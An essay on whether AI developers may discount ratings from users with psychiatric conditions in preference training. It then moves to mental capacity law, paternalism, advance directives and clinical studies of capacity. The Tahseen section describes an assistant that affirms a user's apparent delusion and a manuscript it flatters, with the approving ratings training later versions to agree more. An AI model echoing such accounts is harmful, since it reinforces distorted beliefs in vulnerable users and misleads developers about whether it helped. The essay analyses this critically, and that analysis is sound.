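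A preference can also depend on a factual belief that the person doesn't state. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. If Ruth wants the transfer guide because she wrongly believes that the government guarantees the venture, a developer can give her preference less weight without judging her values.

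Which ratings a developer may ignore also depends on why it asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may apply the developer's standards to cases it has no time to judge, in which case the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. They may provide evidence about facts, where expertise counts, or about what the community thinks. Or they may act as a "mini-legislature" that helps decide how the system should behave. If raters have this third role, excluding them for poor judgement would be like removing voters from the electoral roll for the same reason.

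Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any such authority. If anyone has it, it is a representative group to which the company has agreed to defer. Ruth's authority over her own savings does not extend to training, because her thumbs-down also influences what the assistant does with strangers' savings. In training, she can reasonably ask for the same share in the decision as everyone else.

The ways of discounting Ruth therefore deny her different things:

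- If the developer never recruits people like her, it denies them a share in deciding how the assistant behaves, and it also misses facts that they are well placed to notice.
- If it recruits her but marks her down as unreliable, it denies that she is a competent judge. This is a mistake about her value judgements, since an unusual priority is not an error.
- If the assistant overrides her request in the conversation, it denies her authority over her own life, even if it believes everything she has told it.

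A developer can go further and replace the preference she expressed with the one it thinks she really has. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for biased feedback, concedes that this risks paternalism. A minority can also lose influence without anyone deciding to discount it, because a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices follows the majority, as Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) show in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*.

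### Tahseen's case for screening

The discussion so far has concerned people whom others trust too little. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) worries about the opposite error. Psychiatrists call it collusion when a clinician accepts an unreliable account without checking it against observation, other informants or the known pattern of the illness. This is an error even if the patient is completely honest. A patient who faces detention may play down psychotic symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Someone who has spent years in institutions may have learned to describe their needs in ways that standard assessments do not capture. In each case the clinician's task is "not to disbelieve, but to test the account".

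Tahseen, a psychiatrist, argues that an AI system can reproduce this error under three conditions:

1. Nobody has assessed how reliable the source of the input is.
2. The system's training or design rewards agreement with that input.
3. Nothing checks the input against other evidence.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his neighbours are sending him messages through the wifi. The assistant agrees, he gives the reply a thumbs-up, and the developer uses that rating to train the next version. All three conditions hold, and the next version will be slightly more likely to agree with someone like him.

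Tahseen thinks the comparison is weakest for the text from which models first learn to write, where the problem is which texts are included rather than training that rewards agreement. It is strongest for preference data and live conversations, where the system learns from or adapts to what people approve of. Tahseen also says the comparison fails in some respects, since a model has no intentions and no relationship with a patient, and the "clinician" is really a scattered group of data curators and raters who owe no professional duty to any particular user.

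Developers already filter training text, write principles for models and test their reward models. Tahseen objects that none of these methods starts from clinical knowledge of when people's accounts of themselves are unreliable. For example, an assistant that looks up authoritative documents can correct a false claim about a drug, but it cannot find out from them whether a man's neighbours are really persecuting him.

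Tahseen's main proposal is a labelling scheme, written with clinicians, that specifies when raters should prefer an answer that challenges an apparently distorted account over one that affirms it. It would cover psychosis, mania, crises and "secondary gain" (what a person stands to gain from a symptom). Developers would publish the scheme, measure how far raters agree, and compare the model's behaviour before and after training on the resulting labels. Tahseen also wants frameworks for trustworthy health AI to include the reliability of self-reports as a criterion, and wants clinicians to ask patients routinely about their use of AI. These are first proposals, and Tahseen says that nobody yet knows whether involving clinicians would make models safer.

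### Evidence of distortion or diagnosis?

The argument shows that a user's approval is not good evidence that an answer helped them. But none of the three conditions involves a diagnosis. A novelist who gives a thumbs-up when an assistant calls his dull manuscript a masterpiece meets all of them. If the problem is unchecked approval, developers have reason to check the approval of all users.

Screening by diagnosis would do this badly. Suppose that 1,000 users with bipolar disorder rate answers in a given week and 50 of them are manic. Excluding the whole group would discard 950 people's ratings to remove the doubtful ratings of 50, and would still keep ratings from people with undiagnosed mania. Tahseen cites reports of delusions associated with AI use in people with no history of psychosis, whom the screening would also miss. A diagnosis also wouldn't show which way to correct a rating.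 Tahseen's examples include one patient who makes things sound better than they are and another who makes them sound worse.

The labelling scheme is better than this because it evaluates answers to a particular account and does not require knowing who gave the rating. Its weak point is the phrase "apparently distorted", since somebody has to decide what appears distorted. Staff mistook M.G.'s true account of his relative's abuse for a delusion. Secondary gain needs even more care, because the suspicion that patients exaggerate pain to get opioids is the one Kathryn could not overcome.

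Developers are also poorly placed to test an account the way Tahseen describes. A psychiatrist can ask another question, watch the patient for a week or call his sister, but a developer usually has only a transcript and a rating. A developer that gives the rating less weight without getting more evidence has disbelieved the user without testing the account.

Some checks don't require any medical information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether people give consistent ratings when an item is repeated or reworded. In existing rating data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts, so such a filter can substantially change what a model learns. But it would not have worked well for Ruth. She might have given the same answer all night in September and passed. If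 the developer compared that answer with her view in March, it might conclude that she had no real preference, even though she had a different one in each month.

### Preferences that a rating form cannot record

A rating can be given full weight and still leave out most of what the person meant, because the form has no place for it. Carmita Wood had to describe her reasons for leaving Cornell as "personal". A man who has heard mostly friendly voices for twenty years might ask an assistant how to mention them to a new flatmate, and get a polite, accurate answer that urges him to see a doctor at once. The answer would earn full marks on a form that rates politeness, accuracy and encouraging professional help. He would have nowhere on the form to object that the answer treated an ordinary part of his life as an emergency.

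The concepts he needs already exist. Slack and Barclay describe the Hearing Voices Network, whose members may understand their voices as a response to trauma, a spiritual experience or a special gift. They also describe Holly, who told her psychiatrist about voices that were positive and meaningful to her, only to be sent for tests of her brain's electrical activity and told that she was hallucinating. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2023), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, warn that forcing experiences into an established diagnostic framework can cause hermeneutical injustice. If the people who write the form have only the psychiatrist's concepts, they would treat the man's rating as a symptom, as the psychiatrist treated Holly's account.

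Every form leaves something out, usually without wronging anyone. An omission becomes a hermeneutical injustice when the form lacks a category because the people who needed it had no part in writing the form. The usual quality checks are unlikely to reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so testing for consistency will not show that they mean different things.

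Agreement between raters is no better as a check. Coyne explains that agreement makes sense as a measure of quality when there is a single standard to find, but not when raters are there to represent a range of views. Ten psychiatrists could all agree that the answer about the flatmate was excellent. This is a problem for Tahseen's scheme, which would use agreement as one of its measures, although Tahseen insists that people with lived experience have a role in governing it. They would need that role while the categories were still being written. A comment box would also help if someone read the comments and turned recurring complaints into new categories.

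### When discounting in training would be justified

Discounting a rating in training is less drastic than overriding a person in conversation, but it is harder to notice and affects more people. The arguments above support discounting a rating only if the following conditions all hold:

1. The developer can identify the claim it doubts, and it is a claim that could be mistaken. A false belief about an investment qualifies, but a taste for blunt answers does not.
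2. There is evidence of distortion in the conversation or the rating, of a kind that would also count against someone with no diagnosis. A diagnosis may add to that evidence where it bears on the claim, but it is never enough by itself.
3. The developer has measured how often its check is wrong, including among people with psychiatric diagnoses, and reduces the weight no further than the check's accuracy warrants.
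4. The check applies to approval as strictly as to complaints. Otherwise a developer could drop angry ratings of its cautious answers and keep grateful ratings of its flattering ones.
5. Only the doubtful rating loses weight. The person's other ratings still count, and the remaining data still represent people with the same diagnosis.
6. People with lived experience help to write the criteria, and outside auditors can find errors and have them corrected. Individual appeals would hardly be practical with millions of clicks.

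Ruth's thumbs-down in September fails the first condition because she gave no reason for it. Suppose the developer asks, and she replies that the assistant should have told her how to make the transfer. Her two hours of sleep and the two days she has known about the venture are then reasons to doubt that the transfer guide would have served her better, as they would be for anyone. If the other conditions hold, the developer may give that rating less weight. If she replies instead that the assistant got the venture's registration date wrong, the developer should look up the date. Neither reply gives the developer a reason to discount what she said in March about crisis-line numbers.

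## When law and ethics allow a stated wish to be overridden

Courts and doctors had to decide when to override a person's stated wishes long before AI developers did. In England and Wales, the main law on this is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers decisions about money and housing as well as medical treatment. It uses a functional test, which looks at how the person makes the decision.

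The starting point is that everyone has capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they do not. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not deciding
- retain that information, if only for a short time
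- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

Three further rules protect the person. Before concluding that the person lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide, for example by using simple language or pictures. They may not conclude that the person lacks capacity merely because a decision is unwise. They also may not base that conclusion merely on the person's age, appearance, or a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions.

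An assessor who met Ruth in September might ask how she would pay her rent if the venture failed. If she says it can't fail because she can feel in her body that it will succeed, she may be unable to use the warning "you could lose everything" in her decision, even if she understands it and can repeat it ten minutes later. If she says instead that she would move in with her sister and return to her old job, she is probably weighing the risk, even if the investment is foolish. But nobody can observe her weighing it, and an assessor who dislikes her choice will be tempted to infer that she can't have weighed it properly.

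### One refusal under three tests

The English case of *Re C*, reported in 1994, concerned C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of survival at 15% without a below-knee amputation. C refused the operation, and he also falsely believed he had had a great international career as a doctor.

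A test based on diagnosis would have barred C from making this decision, and every other one, because he had schizophrenia. A test based on outcome would also have overruled his refusal, since he would probably die without the operation. But it would equally have overruled a man with no diagnosis who made the same choice, and if C had agreed to the operation, it would have given nobody a reason to ask whether he understood it.

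The judge used a forerunner of today's functional test. He found that C, despite delusions about his career, had understood, believed and weighed what the doctors told him about his foot. C kept his leg and survived, but the ruling would have been just as sound if he had died, because it concerned only his ability to decide.

The functional test still has a diagnostic element, because the Act applies only when an impairment of the mind or brain causes the inability to decide. A healthy man who is too frightened of his brother to think clearly therefore does not lack capacity under the Act.

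A person's wishes still count after they are found to lack capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests, which includes considering their past and present wishes, particularly anything relevant they wrote while they had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider whether and when capacity is likely to return, and whether something less restrictive would work as well. In Ruth's case, these requirements favour a delay over anything permanent.

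### Whether risk raises the standard

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that a riskier choice should require more capacity. A woman with pneumonia who accepts antibiotics needs only a rough idea of what they do. If she refuses them and may die as a result, her doctors should expect much better reasoning, because wrongly accepting her choice would be a far worse mistake.

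This has the odd result, which Buchanan and Brock accepted, that she could have the capacity to accept a tablet but not to refuse it. Critics such as Mark Wicclair replied that she is choosing between the same two options either way and needs the same understanding of them. If doctors raise the standard only when she disagrees with them, they are judging her capacity by the outcome after all.

When a decision carries more risk, it is better to assess the person's capacity more carefully while keeping the same standard for capacity. A doctor might accept a one-line answer from a man declining a cold remedy but spend an hour with a woman refusing antibiotics. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires anyone who restrains a person lacking capacity to reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and to keep it proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

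This does not solve the whole problem. If the doctor has done everything possible and still thinks it 40% likely that the woman lacks capacity, the balance of probabilities standard allows her to refuse and die. Anyone who finds that intolerable will still be drawn to Buchanan and Brock's view.

### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. Mill thought a passer-by may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Philosophers following Joel Feinberg call this soft paternalism, which means overriding a choice that is not really the person's own because they are misinformed, under pressure or unable to decide. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice that is the person's own, for their own good. An example would be holding the man back even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and had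 decided to risk it.

The capacity test permits soft paternalism but rules out hard paternalism, because it protects unwise decisions. A soft paternalist might delay Ruth's transfer to find out whether she is manic, but would have to allow it if she were well and merely reckless. A hard paternalist could stop it simply because it was a terrible investment.

Hard paternalism is sometimes defensible. Seat-belt laws override some deliberate choices, and people reason badly about money often enough to make similar rules for investments attractive. But that is an argument for protecting all investors, not for restricting Ruth while letting her neighbour put his savings into the same venture.

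Soft paternalism has its own weakness, which is that almost any choice can seem not to be "really" the person's own to an observer who dislikes it.

### When an illness produces the wish

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women and girls with anorexia for a study published in 2003. The participants generally did well on a standard capacity interview, showing that they understood their illness and could reason about treatment. Yet being thin mattered more to some of them than staying alive. They had considered the risk of death and gave it little weight.

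Tan and colleagues suggested that "pathological values", which come from the illness, might undermine a person's competence to refuse treatment even when her reasoning is intact. This captures something the four abilities miss. It is also dangerous, because letting doctors dismiss a value as a symptom comes close to returning to the test by diagnosis. Hunger strikers and religious ascetics also value something above food, and sometimes above life.

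It helps to ask whether the value arrived with the illness, whether it fades when the patient improves, and whether she disowns it. In later interviews with 29 young women, published in 2011, Tony Hope, Tan and colleagues found that many spoke of a real self distinct from the anorexia, though they described the relationship between the two in different ways. If a woman says her wish to starve isn't really hers, others have a reason to resist it that doesn't depend on their own values. But a woman who fell ill at 13 and is now 30 has never been a healthy adult, so she may have no earlier view to compare with her present one.

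The comparison is easier with mania because the episodes end. Ruth is well for most of the year, and people who know her can say what she cares about then. But showing that mania caused her wish isn't enough to dismiss it as false. She may have wanted to leave her job for years and had the courage only in September. Love and grief also change what people want, and an antidepressant may restore someone's wish to live, but people don't usually dismiss these wishes because of their cause.

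The reasons against the transfer are that Ruth may be unable to take in the risk and that it conflicts with what she wants the rest of the time. If she still wants it after a fortnight of proper sleep, that is good evidence that the wish is hers. Waiting is therefore a useful test when delay would do little harm, as with most investments. It is not an option for a woman who is starving to death, because she could die before she is well enough to be asked again.

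### The case against overriding anyone

Article 12 of the UN disability convention guarantees people with disabilities equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this as ruling out all three tests, including the functional one.

The argument depends on distinguishing mental capacity from legal capacity. The Committee agrees that mental capacity, which functional tests assess, varies by person and circumstance. Legal capacity is the right to hold rights and to make decisions with legal effect, such as selling a house. The Committee holds that everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, so weak decision-making skills can never justify removing it.

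It objects that authorities apply functional tests in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and that the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind. Ruth's case shows the discrimination, because her neighbour could make the same transfer at four in the morning without anyone asking whether he had weighed it.

The Committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making, in which others decide for a person, with supported decision-making. Ruth might choose a friend to go through the figures with her, or her bank might explain the risks in a form she could follow. She could also refuse this help, and would keep the right to take risks and make mistakes. If significant efforts failed to establish what a person wanted, others would act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on their view of the person's best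 interests. The Committee also wants forced psychiatric treatment to end, even in a crisis.

So if Ruth turned down all help, she would lose her money. But the Committee accepts limits on legal capacity that apply to everyone on the same basis, such as those that follow bankruptcy. By the same reasoning, a bank could hold every large payment to a new recipient for three days, which would protect Ruth without anyone assessing her mental capacity. This is a good solution for bank transfers, but it doesn't help with someone who is refusing food.

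### Replies to the Committee

In its *WPA Statement on General Comment to the CRPD*, the World Psychiatric Association interprets the Committee's position as ruling out hospitalisation or treatment without consent in any circumstances. A man delirious from an infection might try to climb out of a fourth-floor window because he thinks the ward is on fire. His wish to get out would be clear. A defender of the Committee could say that he really wants to survive, so pulling him back respects his will. This is Mill's answer about the bridge, and it is sound, but it means that somebody else has decided which of the man's wishes counts.

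Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, therefore accepts only part of the Committee's programme. Donnelly argues that the law should give more weight to will and preferences and provide more support, but that it cannot and should not abolish all substitute decision-making.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing "will" from "preferences". A person's will consists of their deep and fairly stable values, while a preference is what they want at the moment. Szmukler argues that the will should usually prevail when the two conflict, and that capacity assessment can help show whether they do. Flynn (2019) opposes this use of capacity assessment in *The rejection of capacity assessments*. The Committee's wording does not settle this disagreement. According to *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*,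 the general comment did not fully develop its claims about what Article 12 requires, and the demand to replace best interests remains controversial.

Dawson and Szmukler made a similar complaint about discrimination years before the general comment, in *Fusion of mental health and incapacity legislation* (2006), but proposed a different remedy. C could refuse an amputation, yet the Mental Health Act 1983 allowed psychiatrists to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will, even if he had capacity. Dawson and Szmukler saw no good reason for this difference. They proposed a single law under which doctors could treat someone without consent only if that person lacked capacity, whatever the illness.

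Under their proposal, a woman with bipolar disorder who had capacity could refuse lithium just as a diabetic can refuse insulin. A surgical patient who lacked capacity and fought off treatment would get safeguards like those of a detained psychiatric patient, including access to a tribunal. The criminal law would deal with people who had capacity and harmed others, whether or not they had a mental disorder.

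Merging mental health law and capacity law would not necessarily reduce coercion. Dawson and Szmukler point out that doctors might intervene earlier, since they would no longer have to wait for a risk of harm. *Harnessing the power of fusion* warns of significant undesirable consequences, especially for people with general medical disorders, and suggests that the reasons for merging the laws may be too flawed to fix. The Committee would also object, because a functional test would still decide who loses the right to refuse. The two laws remain separate in most of the UK and Ireland, according to *Unified mental health and capacity law* (2025).

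In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) concerned people who lack the capacity to decide where to live and whose care amounts to confinement. The court ruled that they may still validly consent to the confinement through their wishes and feelings, if they are aware enough of their situation to know and communicate whether they are happy with it. It overruled its own 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, which lawyers had taken to mean that someone without capacity could never give this consent.

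A man with dementia may seem content in a care home he is not allowed to leave. If his contentment counts as consent, he is not legally deprived of his liberty. The statutory safeguards for people in his position, which Enfield Council mentions in its briefing on the case, then do not apply. The court added that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. But the home has more reason to question his complaints than his contentment, and he may seem content only because he has learned that complaining achieves nothing.

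### What the Mental Health Act 2025 changed

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which amends the 1983 Act for England and Wales, keeps mental health law and capacity law separate but brings some of the language of capacity law into psychiatry. Clinicians will have to consider a detained patient's past and present wishes, help the patient take part in the decision, and avoid relying solely on a condition that may lead people to make unjustified assumptions.

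It also makes overriding a refusal harder without forbidding it. At present, psychiatrists can medicate a detained patient against the patient's will for three months before they need a second opinion. Under the new rules, if the patient has capacity and refuses, or made a valid refusal in advance, psychiatrists will need a "compelling reason" and a second doctor's certificate from the start, except in certain urgent cases.

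A compelling reason is easier to establish than it sounds. One exists if the patient has refused every other appropriate treatment available, or if there is no other. A man who refuses one antipsychotic because it makes him gain weight can therefore avoid it if he accepts another appropriate one. If he refuses them all, the condition is met, so he has a say in which drug he takes but no reliable right to take none, even if he has capacity. Treating him against his will is still hard paternalism when the only aim is his own good.

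One change goes further by preventing doctors from bypassing these rules to urgently relieve serious suffering when a patient has capacity and refuses treatment. Doctors will still be able to do so to save the patient's life.

The Act's first provisions came into force in February 2026 and included none of these treatment rules. They concern moving certain detainees to hospital and the conditions for discharging some offenders, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) explains. In April 2026 a health minister promised a formal consultation on the accompanying code of practice for early 2027, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament.

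### Earlier wishes against later ones

An advance directive lets people say while well how they want to be treated when they are unwell. *Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity* notes that in England and Wales, a valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment binds doctors even if the patient may die as a result. The main exception is psychiatric treatment under the Mental Health Act. A request for a particular treatment does not bind doctors.

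The *Mental Health Act 2025* adds "advance choice documents", in which people with capacity record their decisions, wishes or feelings about a future psychiatric admission. Once this part of the Act is in force, health authorities will have to arrange information and help for people who might write one. Clinicians will have to take the documents into account and give a reason for departing from them, according to NHS Providers, an association of health service organisations. Clinicians will not have to follow the documents.

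A self-binding directive is a person's advance request to be treated even if they later refuse. In March, Ruth might write, "If I stop sleeping and start giving money away, take me to hospital and give me the drug that worked last time, even if I refuse." Dutch law provides for such directives. People often call them Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

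If Ruth has lost capacity by September, the argument for following her directive is strong. Somebody has to decide for her, and following the directive means relying on her judgement rather than a stranger's. She knows more than any doctor about what her episodes are like and what she will have to live with afterwards.

But she may want it to take effect earlier, while treatment could still prevent the worst of the episode and she can still make decisions. The directive would then override a decision she is still capable of making, though capable people are normally free to change their minds. In English law, an advance refusal applies only once the person has lost capacity, and they can withdraw it at any time before that. The Committee instead wants people to specify in the document when it takes effect, with no capacity assessment. That would let Ruth choose an earlier start, but the Committee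 also opposes forced treatment, so nobody could carry out the directive over her objections.

Critics of self-binding object that it disregards the wishes of the later self, who is the one in hospital. When Ruth signed in March, she may have forgotten how frightening a locked ward is, or her family may have pressed her. Defenders can reply that ignoring the directive fails the Ruth of March, who had thought it through and will be left with the debts. Either side has to favour one self over the other, but a narrow directive makes that choice less drastic. It could name clear warning signs and one trusted person to confirm them, expire after a year, and authorise only steps that others can reverse.

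Someone would still have to listen to what she said in September. She might object that the drug named in the directive gave her tremors when she took it in June. Nothing about that objection is manic, and she could not have known about the tremors in March.

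## Clinical studies of capacity, hindsight and advance directives

Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have tested how often psychiatric inpatients have the capacity to make treatment decisions, as the law presumes they do. Their results vary widely depending on which patients they test, how soon after admission they test them, and what they count as lacking capacity.

### The MacArthur study

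The best-known of these projects is the American study that Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) report in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*. They tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with someone living in the same area who was similar in age, sex, race, education and occupation and had never been in hospital for a mental disorder or a heart condition.

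One test measured understanding by having participants explain, in their own words, five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments. Another measured whether patients accepted that they had the illness and that treatment might help. A third used a story about someone choosing between treatments to score participants' reasoning, such as whether they compared the options and thought about everyday consequences.

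Only a minority in any group showed significant impairment, though it was more common in schizophrenia than in depression. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which uses the same data, defines impairment statistically rather than legally, as a score at least two standard deviations below the average for everyone tested. The tests identified similar numbers of people as impaired, but not the same people, so the total rose when failing any one test counted as impairment. On that broader count, 52% of the patients with schizophrenia and 24% of those with depression had impaired capacity. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a 2007 review by Okai, Owen and colleagues, quotes these figures.

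These figures could be too high or too low. Clinicians asked the researchers not to approach some patients, often because they were too acutely ill, and the study enrolled only about a quarter of eligible psychiatric admissions. But most patients took the tests within days of arriving, before medication could have had much effect, and some would probably have scored better a few weeks later.

### What the reviews found

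Okai and colleagues found 37 papers, which used 29 tools for assessing capacity. In the studies that classed inpatients as either having or lacking capacity, the median proportion lacking it was 29%, and the range was 10% to 95%. The 95% figure came from a study of voluntary inpatients. Its assessors had set a high standard for capacity, which required insight into the disorder.

Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies of psychiatric and medical patients. They estimated that 45% of psychiatric patients lacked the capacity to consent to treatment or admission (95% CI 39% to 51%), compared with 34% of medical patients (95% CI 25% to 44%). The difference was not statistically significant.

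*Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024), a newer review of 20 studies published up to May 2022, concludes that more than half of psychiatric inpatients could decide about their treatment or admission. It also shows that estimates depend heavily on the threshold for incapacity. In one Irish sample of 215 inpatients, fewer than 2% lacked capacity when researchers counted only those who did very badly on every part of a standard interview, but 35% lacked it under Irish legal criteria.

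Measured capacity also varies with the patient's situation. In one study, 76% of involuntary patients had low capacity, compared with 30% of voluntary ones. In another, the share of patients lacking capacity fell from 24% at admission to 5% at follow-up. Patients also did worse when an assessment covered two decisions at once, so some apparent incapacity may come from asking a sick person to consider too much.

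*A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* optimistically estimates that up to three quarters of people with severe mental disorders may have capacity. But one of the two reviews behind this claim found a median of 48% for schizophrenia and similar disorders.

Hospital records can overstate how often psychiatric patients lack capacity. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports that patients lacked capacity in 64% of the admissions where clinicians had assessed it, and in 69% of the assessed admissions for bipolar disorder. But clinicians had recorded an assessment for only 12% of bipolar admissions, and they presumably assessed mostly patients whose capacity they already doubted.

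Assessors who use the same method to judge capacity tend to agree. Okai and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.81, where 0 means two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If both assessors thought that 30% of patients lacked capacity, they would agree on about 92 patients in 100 at that kappa. The median was only 0.45 between a researcher's formal assessment and the treating clinician's view, which means agreement on about 77 patients in 100 under the same assumption.

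In these comparisons, clinicians always judged fewer patients to lack capacity than researchers did. Okai and colleagues suggest that clinicians may presume capacity when a patient accepts the treatment offered. This saves time but doesn't protect patients who agree without understanding. In one study of voluntary admissions, as many as half the patients had significant impairments.

Marcó-García and colleagues also mention two studies in which black patients were less likely than white patients to have capacity. The difference was no longer statistically significant once researchers allowed for diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm, but the reviewers call for more research into whether assessors are biased.

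### What a rule based on diagnosis would get wrong

If a hospital had 1,000 psychiatric inpatients, all with a psychiatric diagnosis, and 1,000 medical patients without one, 450 of the psychiatric patients and 340 of the medical patients would lack capacity for a treatment decision, based on the averages from Lepping and colleagues. Discounting the preferences of only those with a psychiatric diagnosis would therefore discount 550 patients who have capacity and miss the 340 medical patients who lack it.

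This rule wrongly discounts 550 psychiatric patients who have capacity. It also misses all 340 medical patients who lack it, such as a man delirious from an infection. It classifies 1,110 of the 2,000 patients correctly, while presuming that everyone has capacity would classify 1,210 correctly.

However, the presumption would miss 790 people who lack capacity, compared with 340 under the rule, and a miss may be worse than wrongly discounting someone. If it is twice as bad, the rule is worth having on the psychiatric wards, where it prevents 450 misses but causes 550 wrongful discounts. But the same reasoning would justify discounting everyone on the medical wards, where 340 misses slightly outweigh 660 wrongful discounts, and few people would accept that. If the figure for the psychiatric wards is the 29% from Okai and colleagues instead of 45%, the case for discounting everyone is stronger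 on the medical wards.

On real wards, some medical patients also have a psychiatric diagnosis, so the rule would identify a few of the 340 and wrongly discount some other patients. It would do much worse outside hospital, because most people with a diagnosis are not ill enough to be in hospital and are presumably more likely to have capacity.

A person's current state is more informative than the diagnosis. In one study in the review by Marcó-García and colleagues, 97% of inpatients with mania lacked capacity to decide about treatment. In a smaller study included by Okai and colleagues, the figure was 62%. If a psychiatrist found that Ruth was manic in September, that would be a strong reason to assess whether she could decide about treatment. It would also raise doubts about her decision to move her savings, though neither study tested financial decisions.

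### What people say afterwards

The psychiatrist Alan Stone argued that doctors may override a refusal of treatment if the patient lacks capacity and is likely to benefit, because such a patient would probably thank them after recovering. He called this the "thank you" theory.

At the Maudsley Hospital in London, researchers interviewed 200 newly admitted patients and judged that 115 lacked capacity for the main treatment decision. They saw 94 of them again about a month later or at discharge, whichever came first. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 said that the right decisions had been made for them. Twenty-one of the 35 had been detained, and 19 of these agreed that doctors had made decisions for them when they needed it.

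A larger study followed patients detained in 22 English hospitals. A year later, researchers asked them to rate their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and only 40% gave a score above 5. The results of these and two other studies look like this:

| Who answered | When | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 35 London patients who had regained capacity | Discharge or one month | 83% |
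| 49 London patients who had not | Discharge or one month | 41% |
| 1,353 involuntary patients in ten European countries | Three months | 63% |
| 68 involuntary patients in a smaller study | One year after discharge | 60% |
| 396 involuntary patients in England | One year after admission | 40% |

The 83% and the 40% describe different people. The London figure of 83% leaves out everyone who still lacked capacity, and 14 of the 35 patients it covers had never been detained. When the other London patients who answered are included, approval falls to 58%. The English researchers did not test capacity, so their 40% may include the views of people who were unwell again. They also counted a neutral score of 5 as not approving.

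When patients are asked may also matter. A patient may mostly feel relief after a month but know after a year that he lost his job because of the admission. Of these studies, only the smaller one shows how opinion changed within one group. At the start, 72% thought their admission necessary, and a year after discharge 60% did. Most of those who changed their minds had become more critical.

None of these percentages is good evidence that overriding people was right, partly because of dropout. The English study began with 1,570 eligible patients, and only a quarter of them answered a year later. Approval among all of them could have been anywhere from about 10%, if everyone missing disapproved, to about 85%, if everyone missing approved. The researchers thought the true figure might be lower than 40%.

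Patients may also feel pressure to approve. The London researchers stressed that they were independent of the ward staff, but acknowledged that some patients might still have hoped the right answer would get them home sooner. Gratitude is also hard to interpret, because manic episodes eventually end, and someone who feels well again may credit the hospital with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

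Capacity tests partly assess whether patients appreciate that they are ill and that treatment could help, so a patient who still thinks the treatment was a mistake may be less likely to pass. The London researchers assessed capacity before asking for opinions, so those opinions could not directly influence the assessment. But some of the gap between 83% and 41% could still come from the test itself.

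There was also no comparison group. Nobody asked people whose refusals doctors had respected whether they wished someone had overridden them.

These studies show that doctors can't assume patients will later approve of having been admitted involuntarily, and that how staff treat patients may affect whether they do. In England, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that in the European study, 58% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. Staff may have used force on patients who already objected more strongly, so the medication did not necessarily cause the difference.

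### Asking people in advance

Asking people before an episode keeps the pressure of being on a ward, or relief at having recovered, from influencing their answers. In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues published a survey on self-binding directives like the one Ruth might write in March. The respondents were people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder. Of the 565 who gave written answers, 82% endorsed the idea, and most of those who did explained that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell.

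The 12% of respondents who rejected self-binding directives cited practical problems and human rights concerns. Some also defended the validity of their thinking when unwell, which echoes the objection that self-binding silences the later self. The survey was online and voluntary, so people who wanted nothing more to do with psychiatry may not have taken part. Agreeing with the idea is also easier than signing a document that could put you on a locked ward. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that people with bipolar disorder generally see such directives as an insult.

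Trials have mostly tested less binding documents. In a joint crisis plan, a patient and the clinical team agree what should happen in a future crisis, originally with a neutral third person present. In an English trial published in 2004, 13% of patients with a plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 27% of those without one. The much larger CRIMSON trial, published in 2013, randomised 569 people with psychotic disorders and found almost no difference, with compulsory admission rates of 18% with a plan and 20% without one.

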